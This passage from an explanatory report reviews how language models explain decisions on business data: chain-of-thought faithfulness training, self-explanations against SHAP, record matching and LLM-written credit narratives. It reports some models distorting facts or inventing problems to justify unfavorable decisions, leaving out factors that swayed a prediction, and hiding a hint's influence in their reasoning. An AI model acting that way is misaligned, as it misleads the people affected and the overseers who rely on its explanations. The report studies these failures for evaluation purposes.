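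*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains models directly for simulatability. A model answers a question with and without a planted hint, and an observer model reads its reasoning and predicts the answer it gave without the hint. If the observer is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the observer gets it right, for up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The model can't succeed by always saying the hint influenced it, because that misleads the observer when the hint had no effect.

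When the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another, training raised the share of influential hints that the observer detected from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. A score that combines missed hints and false alarms rose by about 35 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. After training, the model would say it was adjusting its answer to match the user's opinion. It could still follow the hint, because the training rewards disclosing a hint's influence and doesn't penalize following it. Describing the test in the prompt also helped another model, but training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt.

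The improvement extended to unfamiliar hints and new datasets, but hardly to hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. For those, the score rose only from 53 to 57 percent, compared with 34 to 72 percent for hints in favor of an answer. When Hase and Potts trained models on more general related questions, such as the original question with "most" changed to "least", the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Skills didn't transfer between hints and these general questions in either direction. A lender's model trained on planted hints might therefore learn to report that it followed the branch manager's note, but explain ordinary refusals no better than before.

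Karvonen and colleagues got their training to generalize more widely by using thousands of varied cases from their agent's investigations. The trained models became much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own behavior, including on planted hints and on conversations from a source not used in training. They came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that saw only the conversation, but didn't clearly surpass it.

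Training the same models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The larger model got better at attributing its answers to hints, but the smaller one did not. In other cases, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the answer. The models improved most reliably at predicting whether a particular edit would change their answer, but this is the skill a firm needs least, because anyone who can ask the model about an edit can make the edit and find out.

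## How do self-explanations compare with attribution scores on business data?

Most of the experiments described so far used reviews, quiz questions or short messages. A few studies have compared a model's own explanations with attribution scores on business records, such as company accounts, loan applications and product listings. The scores usually did better, but some of the comparisons are weaker than they look.

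### Asking a model what each field does

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, that a LendingClub borrower would repay, and that a Hong Kong finance worker's license would lapse within a month. The researchers then calculated SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset, which took about 1.3 million model calls in all.

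They used these values to classify each numerical field's effect as positive if the correlation between the field's values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. They also asked each model to judge from the field's name alone whether the field's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. One version of the prompt also asked for a brief reason.

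The table shows how often the model's answer matched the direction from SHAP, averaged over the three tasks. The last column gives the ROC-AUC, which measures how well the model predicted. In the bankruptcy task, it is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of bankruptcy to a randomly chosen company that went bankrupt than to a randomly chosen one that did not. It is defined the same way for the other tasks, and random guessing would score 0.5.

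| Model | Match, no reason requested | Match, reason requested | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.55 |

Guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time, but with only 47 fields across the three tasks, a guesser could easily score anywhere from 20 to 47 percent. Only Gemma clearly did better than that. Asking for a reason raised every model's average, but together the models gained only 9 correct answers out of 188, and scores fell in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

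### Was this a fair test?

The researchers asked, "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?" They didn't mention the model's own predictions or ask what a higher value would do. A model might answer "positive" because the field is useful for classification. In the bankruptcy task, "positive" is also ambiguous because the positive outcome is going bankrupt. A model might call the impact of retained earnings positive because they are good for the company, and the researchers would mark it wrong.

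The cut-off of 0.1 is also a problem because a correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large. A field that moves the probability by at most 0.001, but always in the same direction, counts as positive, and a model that sensibly calls it neutral is marked wrong. A field that raises the probability at both very low and very high values might count as neutral even if it matters a great deal. With 250 cases, a field with no real relationship would also pass the cut-off by chance about 11 percent of the time.

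The models were also poor predictors. On the license task, Llama and Qwen scored 0.44 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing, although AlMarri and colleagues describe the results as consistently above chance. Poor prediction may help explain the mismatch between the models' explanations and their attribution scores. A model may have learned from its training text that heavy debts often precede bankruptcy, and repeat this when asked, but make little use of it when it outputs a probability.

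AlMarri and colleagues similarly suspect that the models' answers follow from the field names. They suggest replacing the names with labels such as "f1" and "f2". This would remove the bias, but a model that hasn't been trained on the data has little else to go on, so its predictions would probably get worse.

Most of these objections don't undermine the finding that the models often gave the wrong direction even for the three fields that mattered most to their predictions, where random error is least likely to have changed the sign. A lender therefore can't document how a small model behaves by asking it in general terms what each field does. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a capable model can explain a particular decision.

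### Language models against conventional credit models

Most lenders who want accurate predictions from a table would use gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. LightGBM and XGBoost are popular programs for this. In their separate LendingClub study, AlMarri and colleagues compared LightGBM with three small language models that had not been trained on the loans. LightGBM had a ROC-AUC of 0.73, and the language models had 0.67, 0.65 and 0.61. Combining LightGBM with the best language model gave 0.70, which was worse than LightGBM alone.

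All four models relied heavily on LendingClub's own credit rating, but through different fields. LightGBM's most important field was the sub-grade, which runs from A1 to G5. Among LightGBM's top ten fields, the grade, which is just the letter, had the highest SHAP score for all the language models. Because the sub-grade contains the grade, this difference partly reflects how the models divide their reliance between the two fields.

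A higher interest rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment in the language models, as most people would expect, but raised it in LightGBM. The language models aren't necessarily wrong. LendingClub charged riskier borrowers more, so once LightGBM has taken the sub-grade into account, the rate may reflect something other than that risk.

The study compared self-explanations with SHAP in detail for only two fields, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade. In the self-explanations from all three language models, a higher debt-to-income ratio counted against the applicant. SHAP showed the same effect for two of the models, but for Gemma, the best predictor of the three, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. For the sub-grade, the self-explanations broadly matched the models' behavior.

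Across the three tasks of the other study, the language models and LightGBM agreed on the direction of a field's effect 55 to 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Their rankings of the fields were almost unrelated. A bank that replaces its credit model with a language model therefore can't keep using the old explanations, even if the two systems approve many of the same people.

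Training can narrow the gap in accuracy. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on mortgage approvals. The trained model was nearly as accurate as XGBoost and more accurate than GPT-5, which had no such training. Underwriters and consumers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model, but this preference is evidence only that the explanations were plausible.

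### Can a language model explain another model's score?

A lender could keep its conventional model and have a language model explain the scores. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, using LendingClub data and three commercial language models. They trained an XGBoost credit model and a logistic regression credit model on 24 fields. The logistic regression adds up weighted fields, much as a scorecard does.

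When the prompt included the correct ranking of the fields, the language models copied it almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 attempts was in a field name, where "2 Years" became "2 Months". In the harder test, the language model was given the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the outcome of the loan, and had to name the four most important fields itself. The table shows the share of its choices that were in the true top four, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

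| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four fields at random would score 16.7 percent, so without examples the language models scored close to chance or below it. A score far below chance means the language model consistently favored fields the credit model didn't rely on. For the logistic regression, the reference ranking may also be partly responsible for the low scores. It multiplies each weight by the applicant's value, which is measured from zero. Unless the data are centered on the average, an ordinary income can rank as a leading reason for refusal.

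Mayne and colleagues found that language models can often guess the reasons for each other's predictions. But a credit model gets its weights from past loans, and a language model that hasn't seen those weights can only offer a plausible explanation that may be wrong.

Giving a language model the scores doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave phi-2, a very small language model, the four main drivers of a credit decision, each marked as raising or lowering the risk. In the case they audited, phi-2 wrote that three of the drivers raised the risk, although they were marked as lowering it. Their credit model was hard to describe from general knowledge, since income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest.

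Better models make fewer such mistakes. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared several language models on this task, using data that included personnel records, and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 the most faithful. The smaller models' accounts sometimes reflected prior assumptions instead of the scores, or distorted the facts to justify an unfavorable decision. These errors can be more common for one group than another. In one comparison, the usual top feature ranked first for 57 percent of men but only 38 percent of women, and the accounts named the right feature for 90 percent of men but 65 percent of women.

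When capable models explain their predictions about people, they can also leave out factors that mattered. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the dominant factor. When the researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced but kept her occupation the same, the model reversed its prediction. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the example doesn't show which one was responsible. Testing each change separately or using attribution scores could show this.

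### Matching records

Firms often need to know whether two records describe the same customer or product. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B decide this for 9,568 pairs of records from ten datasets, covering things like cameras, beers and restaurants. The researchers created three of the datasets so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. One of these, FakER, is a stress test with 105 text fields in each record.

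The two commercial models did the matching well, with F1 scores between 0.79 and 1, which makes this a better test than the credit studies. F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches found, and 1 is perfect.

In a single reply, each model gave its answer, a score for every field or word, and an edited pair that should reverse the answer. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They deliberately didn't tell the models how to calculate the scores. According to the preprint, when the researchers asked the models how they had calculated them, the models gave largely inconsistent accounts.

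They compared these self-explanations with three perturbation methods, which change the records and run the model again. Ordinary LIME and SHAP don't suit this task well, because deleting a word from two records that don't match rarely makes them match. *LEMON* (2021) adapts LIME to pairs of records and can replace values as well as mask them. Minun, by Wang and Li (2022), turns one record into the other a word at a time and looks for the shortest series of edits that reverses the model's answer.

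The third method, CERTA, comes from an earlier paper by much the same team, *Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2022). Suppose one shop lists a Nikon D850 and another lists a Nikon D750, and the model says they don't match. CERTA works as follows:

1. Search the first shop's records for one that the model does match with the D750. This is called the support record.
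2. Copy its fields into the D850 listing, in various combinations, and run the model on each altered pair.
3. Record which combinations reverse the answer, then repeat with other support records.
4. Score each field by the share of reversals in which it had changed. If there were 20 reversals and the product name had changed in 18 of them, it scores 0.90.
5. As the counterfactual, return the set of fields whose replacement most often reverses the answer.

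If CERTA copies every field, the D850 listing becomes identical to the support record, which the model has already matched with the D750. So copying some or all of the fields must reverse the prediction, provided that there is a support record and the model always gives the same answer for the same pair. The 2022 paper defines a counterfactual as a changed pair that reverses the prediction, so CERTA returns only changes that worked, and its validity is 1.00 by construction. A model that proposes an edit has to predict the result without trying it, so its validity measures how often that prediction is right.

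### What the comparison found

For the deletion test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10 percent of features, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent, and calculated F1 each time. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better because it means F1 fell sharply once the highest-scoring features were removed.

The table shows averages over the ten datasets. Ranges cover the three prompts.

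| Measure | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, self-explanation of fields | 0.15–0.24 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.18–0.23 |
| Deletion score, self-explanation of words | 0.13–0.17 | 0.20–0.29 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Deletion score, LEMON (fields) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Deletion score, CERTA (fields) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Validity, self-explanation (fields) | 0.71–0.81 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |
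| Validity, Minun (fields) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Validity, CERTA (fields) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perturbation methods did better throughout. The text describes their deletion scores as consistently below 0.1, which is true of the averages but not of every dataset. LEMON, for example, scored 0.35 on FakER with ChatGPT-5. Llama's 0.32 is largely due to a single score of 0.90 on the restaurant data, where the other two prompts gave 0.10 and 0.04.

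Some blocks of numbers also appear twice, which looks like a copying error. ChatGPT-5 and Llama have identical validity for edits to fields on all ten datasets. Llama's deletion scores for the perturbation methods are the same for words and fields, and Claude's scores for fields match ChatGPT-5's scores for words. The gap appears in every block that isn't a duplicate, so the overall result probably holds, but small differences between the models mean little.

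The deletion score also has a weakness because it relies on F1, which gives no credit for correctly rejecting a pair. A model that always answers "no match" scores zero, so a method can do well just by removing information that any match would need. The study doesn't include random deletions for comparison, but the ranking of methods is still informative because every method removed the same share of features.

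For counterfactuals, the gap is smaller than CERTA's perfect record suggests. Roughly four out of five of the models' own edits to fields reversed the answer, and Minun's search did only somewhat better. If a firm tests each edit and discards the failures, all the remaining edits will reverse the answer, as CERTA's do.

The models' importance scores were less stable. Teofili and colleagues measured how similarly each model ranked the fields under different prompts, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlations were 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. A correlation of 0.36 means that two rankings put about 68 percent of pairs of fields in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of this disagreement could be accurate, because a new prompt may change how the model decides as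 well as how it explains the decision. Even so, a firm that rewords its prompt may get different reasons for the same answer.

Scores for fields were also almost unrelated to scores for the words inside them. This may be partly due to averaging. If only one of the six words in a product name such as "Nikon D850 digital camera body black" is decisive, the whole name gets a low average.

A model's scores and its edits should also point to the same fields. For ChatGPT-5, the fields that the edit changed accounted for 72 to 78 percent of the total score, against 28 to 43 percent for Claude. (The paper's text reports the closest agreement for Claude, but its figures show ChatGPT-5 ahead.) ChatGPT-5's share was also higher than CERTA's 49 percent for the same model, but only about a third of the fields that ChatGPT-5 changed were among its top-scoring ones, compared with three quarters for CERTA.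 ChatGPT-5 may have changed many fields at once, which would raise the first measure and lower the second.

### Explanations of wrong answers

With two of the three prompts, Claude's deletion scores were about 0.47 worse for wrong answers than for correct ones. ChatGPT-5, Llama and the perturbation methods showed almost no difference. Teofili and colleagues suggest that models may invent justifications after the fact, and that hard cases produce both errors and muddled explanations.

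The high F1 score could also be a sign that the explanation correctly named what caused a wrong answer. F1 compares the model's answers with the truth, not with its original answers, so if a misleading word caused a wrong answer, removing that word should correct the answer and raise F1. To settle this, the researchers would have to measure how often removing the named features changes the model's original answer, right or wrong.

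### Ellmer: letting the model choose what to test

To cut the number of calls, Teofili and colleagues combine perturbation with self-explanation in a method called Ellmer:

1. Collect the model's importance scores from all three prompts, and take the top k features from each. For fields, k is half of the total, and for words it is five.
2. Keep the k features that appear most often in the three lists.
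3. Add up the scores of the features kept. If the total is below 0.5, increase k and try again, if necessary until every feature is included.
4. Run CERTA, LEMON or Minun, but let it change only those features.

For a pair of records with ten fields in total, testing five reduces the number of possible combinations from 1,024 to 32.

The results were nearly as good as those of the full methods. With CERTA, Ellmer's average deletion score for fields was 0.03 to 0.06, against 0.03 to 0.04 for CERTA alone. With Minun, its validity was 0.82 to 0.89, against 0.84 to 0.91 for Minun alone. Validity with CERTA was again 1.00, which was less certain in advance this time because a search limited to half of the fields could fail to find any reversal. Either the nominated fields were nearly always enough, or the figure leaves out pairs for which the search found no reversal.

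According to the paper's abstract, Ellmer cuts the cost by up to a factor of ten, but according to the results section, it uses ten to a hundred times fewer tokens. It still uses more tokens than a single self-explanation because it needs three self-explanations before the search begins.

Unreliable self-explanations make a good starting point for Ellmer because it only needs the decisive fields to be somewhere in the top half, even if the model ranks them incorrectly. The search then identifies them. For example, when two product listings differ in their model numbers, a language model will almost always name the model number as important.

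In lending or hiring, the model may leave the field that matters off its list, as often happened in the bank BNY's tests on client records, and Ellmer would then never test that field. The check in Ellmer's third step wouldn't help, because it relies on the model's own scores, and a model that gives an applicant's name a score of zero can reach 0.5 without it. A lender using a hybrid method should therefore always add the fields it most needs to rule out, such as names and ZIP codes, along with a few chosen at random.

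## How do firms use these explanations, and do they help people decide?

Financial firms use attribution scores widely, mostly to explain conventional models. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, surveyed 118 firms. According to the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 percent of them used AI, and 81 percent of those used some method of explaining it. The most popular methods were feature importance, at 72 percent, and SHAP, at 64 percent. Feature importance here means a general ranking of a model's inputs, such as the one permutation importance produces. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

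These figures are of limited use for understanding language models, because gradient boosting made up 32 percent of the firms' uses of AI, while transformers, the design behind language models, made up 10 percent. Firms that had the tools also didn't necessarily understand their systems. Only 34 percent of firms using or planning to use AI said they understood it completely, and 46 percent said they understood it partially, largely because they had bought models from other companies.

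### What firms want explained

Before a bank relies on a credit model, people who didn't build it have to check that it makes sense. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate how much capital it must hold against credit losses. Attribution scores show these reviewers patterns to question, such as LightGBM's more favorable predictions for LendingClub borrowers with higher interest rates.

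An analyst investigating a fraud alert has to decide whether to block a payment. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) cites a project by Zhou and colleagues that added written descriptions to SHAP explanations of fraud predictions. The analyst might read that the payment was ten times the customer's usual amount and went to a new recipient, and so know what to check first.

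The scores that explain an insurance price can be amounts of money. If the average premium is £500 and a driver's quote is £620, the scores might be +£90 for a recent claim, +£50 for the postcode and −£20 for low mileage. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests insurers could be allowed to use complex models if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME. It says insurers could consider a simpler model instead where the risks are high or the tools have limitations.

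Firms also predict which customers or employees are about to leave. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* includes a dataset on employees leaving. Feature importance scores are easy to misuse here. If a recent complaint raises a customer's predicted risk of leaving, a phone company could lower the prediction by making it harder to complain, but that wouldn't keep the customer. The scores explain only the prediction, so the company has to test separately whether a discount or a phone call changes what customers do.

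An engineer debugging a document-search assistant can check an explanation more easily. If ContextCite identifies a passage as the source of a bad answer, the engineer can delete the passage, run the question again and immediately see whether the answer improves. The engineer can test a suspected faulty line in a prompt the same way.

### Having a language model write up the scores

Most customers can't interpret a SHAP chart, and many employees can't either. A common solution is to let a conventional model make the prediction, calculate its SHAP scores, and have a language model turn them into a short narrative. The details vary, but the process usually goes like this:

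1. The conventional model predicts, for example, that an applicant will default.
2. SHAP scores every field, and the software keeps the three or four with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
3. The software writes a prompt containing these scores, the applicant's data, some averages for comparison and rules about length and content.
4. The language model writes the narrative.
5. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the scores, and lists the value, direction and rank that it gives for each field.
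6. Ordinary code compares this list with the SHAP table. If they differ, the system can ask for a rewrite or show the reader a chart instead.

The car loan applicant from earlier had scores of 0.16 for debt, 0.15 for late payments and 0.11 for income. The narrative might read, "The main reason was your two late payments. Your debts, at 40 percent of your income, also counted against you, while your steady income of $30,000 worked in your favor."

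| Fact | SHAP table | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, 40 percent of income | First, raises the risk | Second, raises the risk |
| Two late payments | Second, raises the risk | First, raises the risk |
| Income of $30,000 | Third, raises the risk | Third, lowers the risk |

All three values are correct, so value accuracy is 100 percent. Sign accuracy is 67 percent, because the narrative gives the wrong direction for income. Rank accuracy is 33 percent, because two of the three facts are swapped. The swap does little harm, since their scores are almost equal, but the wrong sign could lead the applicant to ignore income when applying again. The check also misses the word "steady", which the language model made up.

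### How often the narratives are wrong

Martens and colleagues printed an example in which GPT-4 explains why a model rejected a loan applicant. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in "their own house", although the table listed the applicant as a renter. The researchers had deliberately used the first response they got.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, compared four language models with human writers from their own research team. Each wrote 60 narratives about loans, students and football matches. The models gave the right direction for 96 to nearly 100 percent of the features, and the humans for about 97 percent. The models were somewhat worse at ranking the features, with 82 to 93 percent correct against 94 to 97 percent for the humans. When the models were given a minimal prompt instead of detailed instructions, their accuracy on direction fell to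 between 77 and 92 percent.

In a more recent study, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, five language models explained 400 unfavorable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission, using three features for each.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
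| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These rates are for single features. If errors are independent, a sign accuracy of 98.6 percent means that about 4 percent of narratives with three features contain a wrong sign:

1 − 0.986<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.04

A lender that sent out 10,000 such narratives would tell about 400 people that something counted against them when it had helped, or the reverse.

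In 86 percent of the wrong signs, the narrative presented a favorable fact as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favorable facts they were given, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3 percent. Sometimes all three features counted in a student's favor, but the predictive model still predicted failure because of other features. In these cases, two of the language models invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

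An accurate narrative can also be less useful to some people than to others. In narratives for rejected law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white applicants that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Because the narratives were limited to 250 words, these assurances left less room for reasons. Narratives for non-white applicants covered 14.7 percent of the less important features when the prompt gave their race, and 28.0 percent when it didn't.

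Language models also tend to correct scores that look wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the ranking and every sign in the SHAP tables before giving them to four language models, so a model might have to write that scoring five goals hurt a football team's chances of an award. Ordinary mistakes should have restored about 4 percent of the original signs, but the models restored 15 to 31 percent. In the student data, this happened most often with past class failures, whose usual effect is obvious.

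This makes it risky to rely on a narrator to find faults in a model. If a coding error caused a credit model to reward missed payments, the SHAP scores would show it, but the loan officer might read in the narrative that missed payments had counted against the applicant, as anyone would expect. A firm can reduce this risk by printing the scores next to the narrative.

### Automatic checks and rewrites

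The checkers are fairly accurate. The one that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used caught all 60 narratives based on scrambled scores and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones. In the fairness study, the checker read 94 of 100 sampled narratives without a mistake.

Rewriting can fix most of the errors that a checker finds. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, taken from the worst of four runs, and 31 of them contained an error. The checker identified which feature was wrong and whether the problem was its value, sign or rank, and the narrator used this feedback to rewrite the narrative. After two rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3 narratives still had errors, or 1 when five different models did the checking and decided by majority vote. Most models improved little after the second rewrite. Many of the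 remaining reported errors were mistakes by the checker, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" didn't make the ranking clear.

Adding a reviewer to make the text flow better undid most of this improvement. With the same model, 28 of the 100 narratives had errors after two rewrites. The reviewer suggested grouping related facts together, which changed their order, and sometimes suggested reversing a fact's effect to fit common sense.

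Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, found a similar conflict between style and accuracy. Their system used GPT-4o to write narratives and to grade them. With the simplest prompt, the grader marked every narrative accurate, but the narratives were long-winded. Adding one to five handwritten examples made them shorter and closer to the style the user wanted, but accuracy fell to around 80 percent. Also adding examples that the system had written and graded as perfect apparently raised accuracy to 95 percent. But the breakdown for the same settings averages only about 80 percent across the nine datasets, so the 95 percent figure probably leaves out some datasets.

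Grading errors caused some of the lost accuracy. The grader gave every narrative in one dataset a zero, probably because the narratives described computer files as "larger" and the grader had no information about typical sizes. Writing and grading a narrative cost less than half a cent, so a firm can afford to check every one. It should still compare a sample of the grades with human judgments on its own data. Zytek and colleagues recommend showing a chart whenever a narrative gets a poor grade.

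Nobody seems to have a good automatic check for invented causes. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked their narrators to suggest why each feature mattered, for example that aggressive play counts against a team because football fans dislike it. A SHAP table can't confirm such explanations. They tried measuring how surprising each suggestion was to another language model. When they altered 47 single sentences to sound unreasonable, 42 became more surprising. But the suggestions in narratives based on reversed scores were often no more surprising than usual, perhaps because the narrators made odd claims sound natural. He and Martens also tried the measure and dropped it as uninformative.

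All these checks compare the narrative with the SHAP table. If the table is misleading, for instance because the baseline was badly chosen, a narrative that passes every check will be misleading too.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

People usually like the narratives. In one survey by Martens and colleagues, members of the public found them convincing 93 percent of the time. In another, 68 people played bank employees and answered questions about a credit model, sometimes with a narrative and sometimes with a SHAP chart. With the narrative, 84 percent chose the right summary of the model's reasons, against 34 percent with the chart. They were also better at predicting the effect of changing two features, at 65 percent against 49 percent.

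The first result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt required GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary. When participants made the credit decision themselves, they agreed with the model 44 percent of the time with either format. The survey didn't record whether the loans were good, so it can't show whether the narratives improved decisions.

A much larger experiment did test people's judgment. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions. Two were correct and three were wrong refusals. The participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for judging correctly whether to accept or challenge each decision.

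The researchers randomly assigned people to different explanations, all presented as tables. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, along with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the features the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each, much like a simplified SHAP chart. A third group saw these features with their sources and averages, and a fourth saw the exact decision rule as well. The results table leaves out the third group, whose results mostly fell between those of the second and fourth.

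| Decision | Correct judgments with the list of data | Change with feature importance | Change with importance, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 point | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one fact alone | 77% | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −7 |

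Feature importance helped people slightly when the algorithm had used wrong data, such as a debt collection that never happened. It made them worse at noticing when the algorithm's reasoning was poor, for example when it refused someone without considering their income of £280,000. Yet 78 percent of the people shown feature importance felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72 percent of those who saw the list of data. They had also understood the explanation, as they were 18 points better at naming the most important feature.

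Belton and colleagues suggest that explaining the rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it is a good rule. Alternatively, extra information may make errors harder to spot, though the group that saw only feature importance had less to read in some respects. The decisions were hypothetical and the algorithm was simple, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real lending. But the harm was limited to wrong decisions, which a refused applicant most needs to recognize.

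Earlier studies had found similar problems. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's wrong recommendations, without improving the joint performance of person and machine. It also cites Jesus and colleagues (2021), who found that fraud analysts reviewing real transactions made less accurate decisions with LIME and SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. The analysts did better with the explanations than with only the data and the model's score, so the score itself seems to have been part of the problem.

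Explanations written by language models carry the same danger. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. *Quality Without Usefulness* argues that written accounts of SHAP scores give people a reason to trust the model but don't help them decide. It also cites evidence that people find empty explanations as satisfying as ones they can act on, and that the trust they report doesn't match how much they rely on the system.

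One small study had a more encouraging result. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. We would expect this if the explanations were mostly right and pointed to the answer. The result doesn't show that people would notice a wrong explanation, an ability that declined in the FCA experiment.

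Firms should therefore be careful with studies that only ask people what they think of an explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, tests how adding written explanations to charts affects perceived understanding and perceived trust. Either could rise while decisions got worse. A better test would be for a firm to add known errors to past cases and measure how many its employees catch with and without the explanation.

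### What different readers need

Developers need the scores themselves, with enough repeated runs to separate real effects from chance. A narrative adds little for them. Martens and colleagues surveyed 36 data scientists, of whom 39 percent said that narratives made them more confident in their understanding of a prediction, while 92 percent thought narratives would do this for the general public. Developers are also looking for odd results, which a narrative may obscure.

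Validators need to know how the model behaves across many cases and how the developers produced the scores, including which baseline and how many samples they used. The guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed require a model's documentation to cover its assumptions and limitations, and its validators to be independent of the people who built it. A validator should therefore recalculate some of the scores instead of relying on the developers' charts.

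Loan officers and fraud analysts have to know when to overrule the model. Under US guidance, the departments that use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its output doesn't make sense. Loan officers and analysts need a few facts they can check against the customer's file, and a warning when the model is uncertain or the case is unusual. Given the results with fraud analysts, a firm could also try having employees make a first judgment from the data before seeing the model's score.

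Customers need to find mistakes and learn what they could change. In the FCA experiment, a list of the data the lender held, with its sources and the averages for other applicants, helped people more than an explanation of which factors were most important in the algorithm's decision. The list doesn't show a refused applicant what would have led to approval, so the lender could add a counterfactual that it has tested on the model. A refusal notice can meet the legal requirements without helping the applicant much.

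## What explanations do the law and regulators require, and can these tools supply them?

In the United States, people who are refused a loan have a legal right to know why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that states its reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. These requirements apply whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model made the decision.

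The rules are stricter about accuracy than about detail. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

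A lawful notice to the car loan applicant could therefore list only debts, late payments and income. This list avoids the wrong signs that language models put into narratives, but the applicant has to guess how much debt the lender would have accepted.

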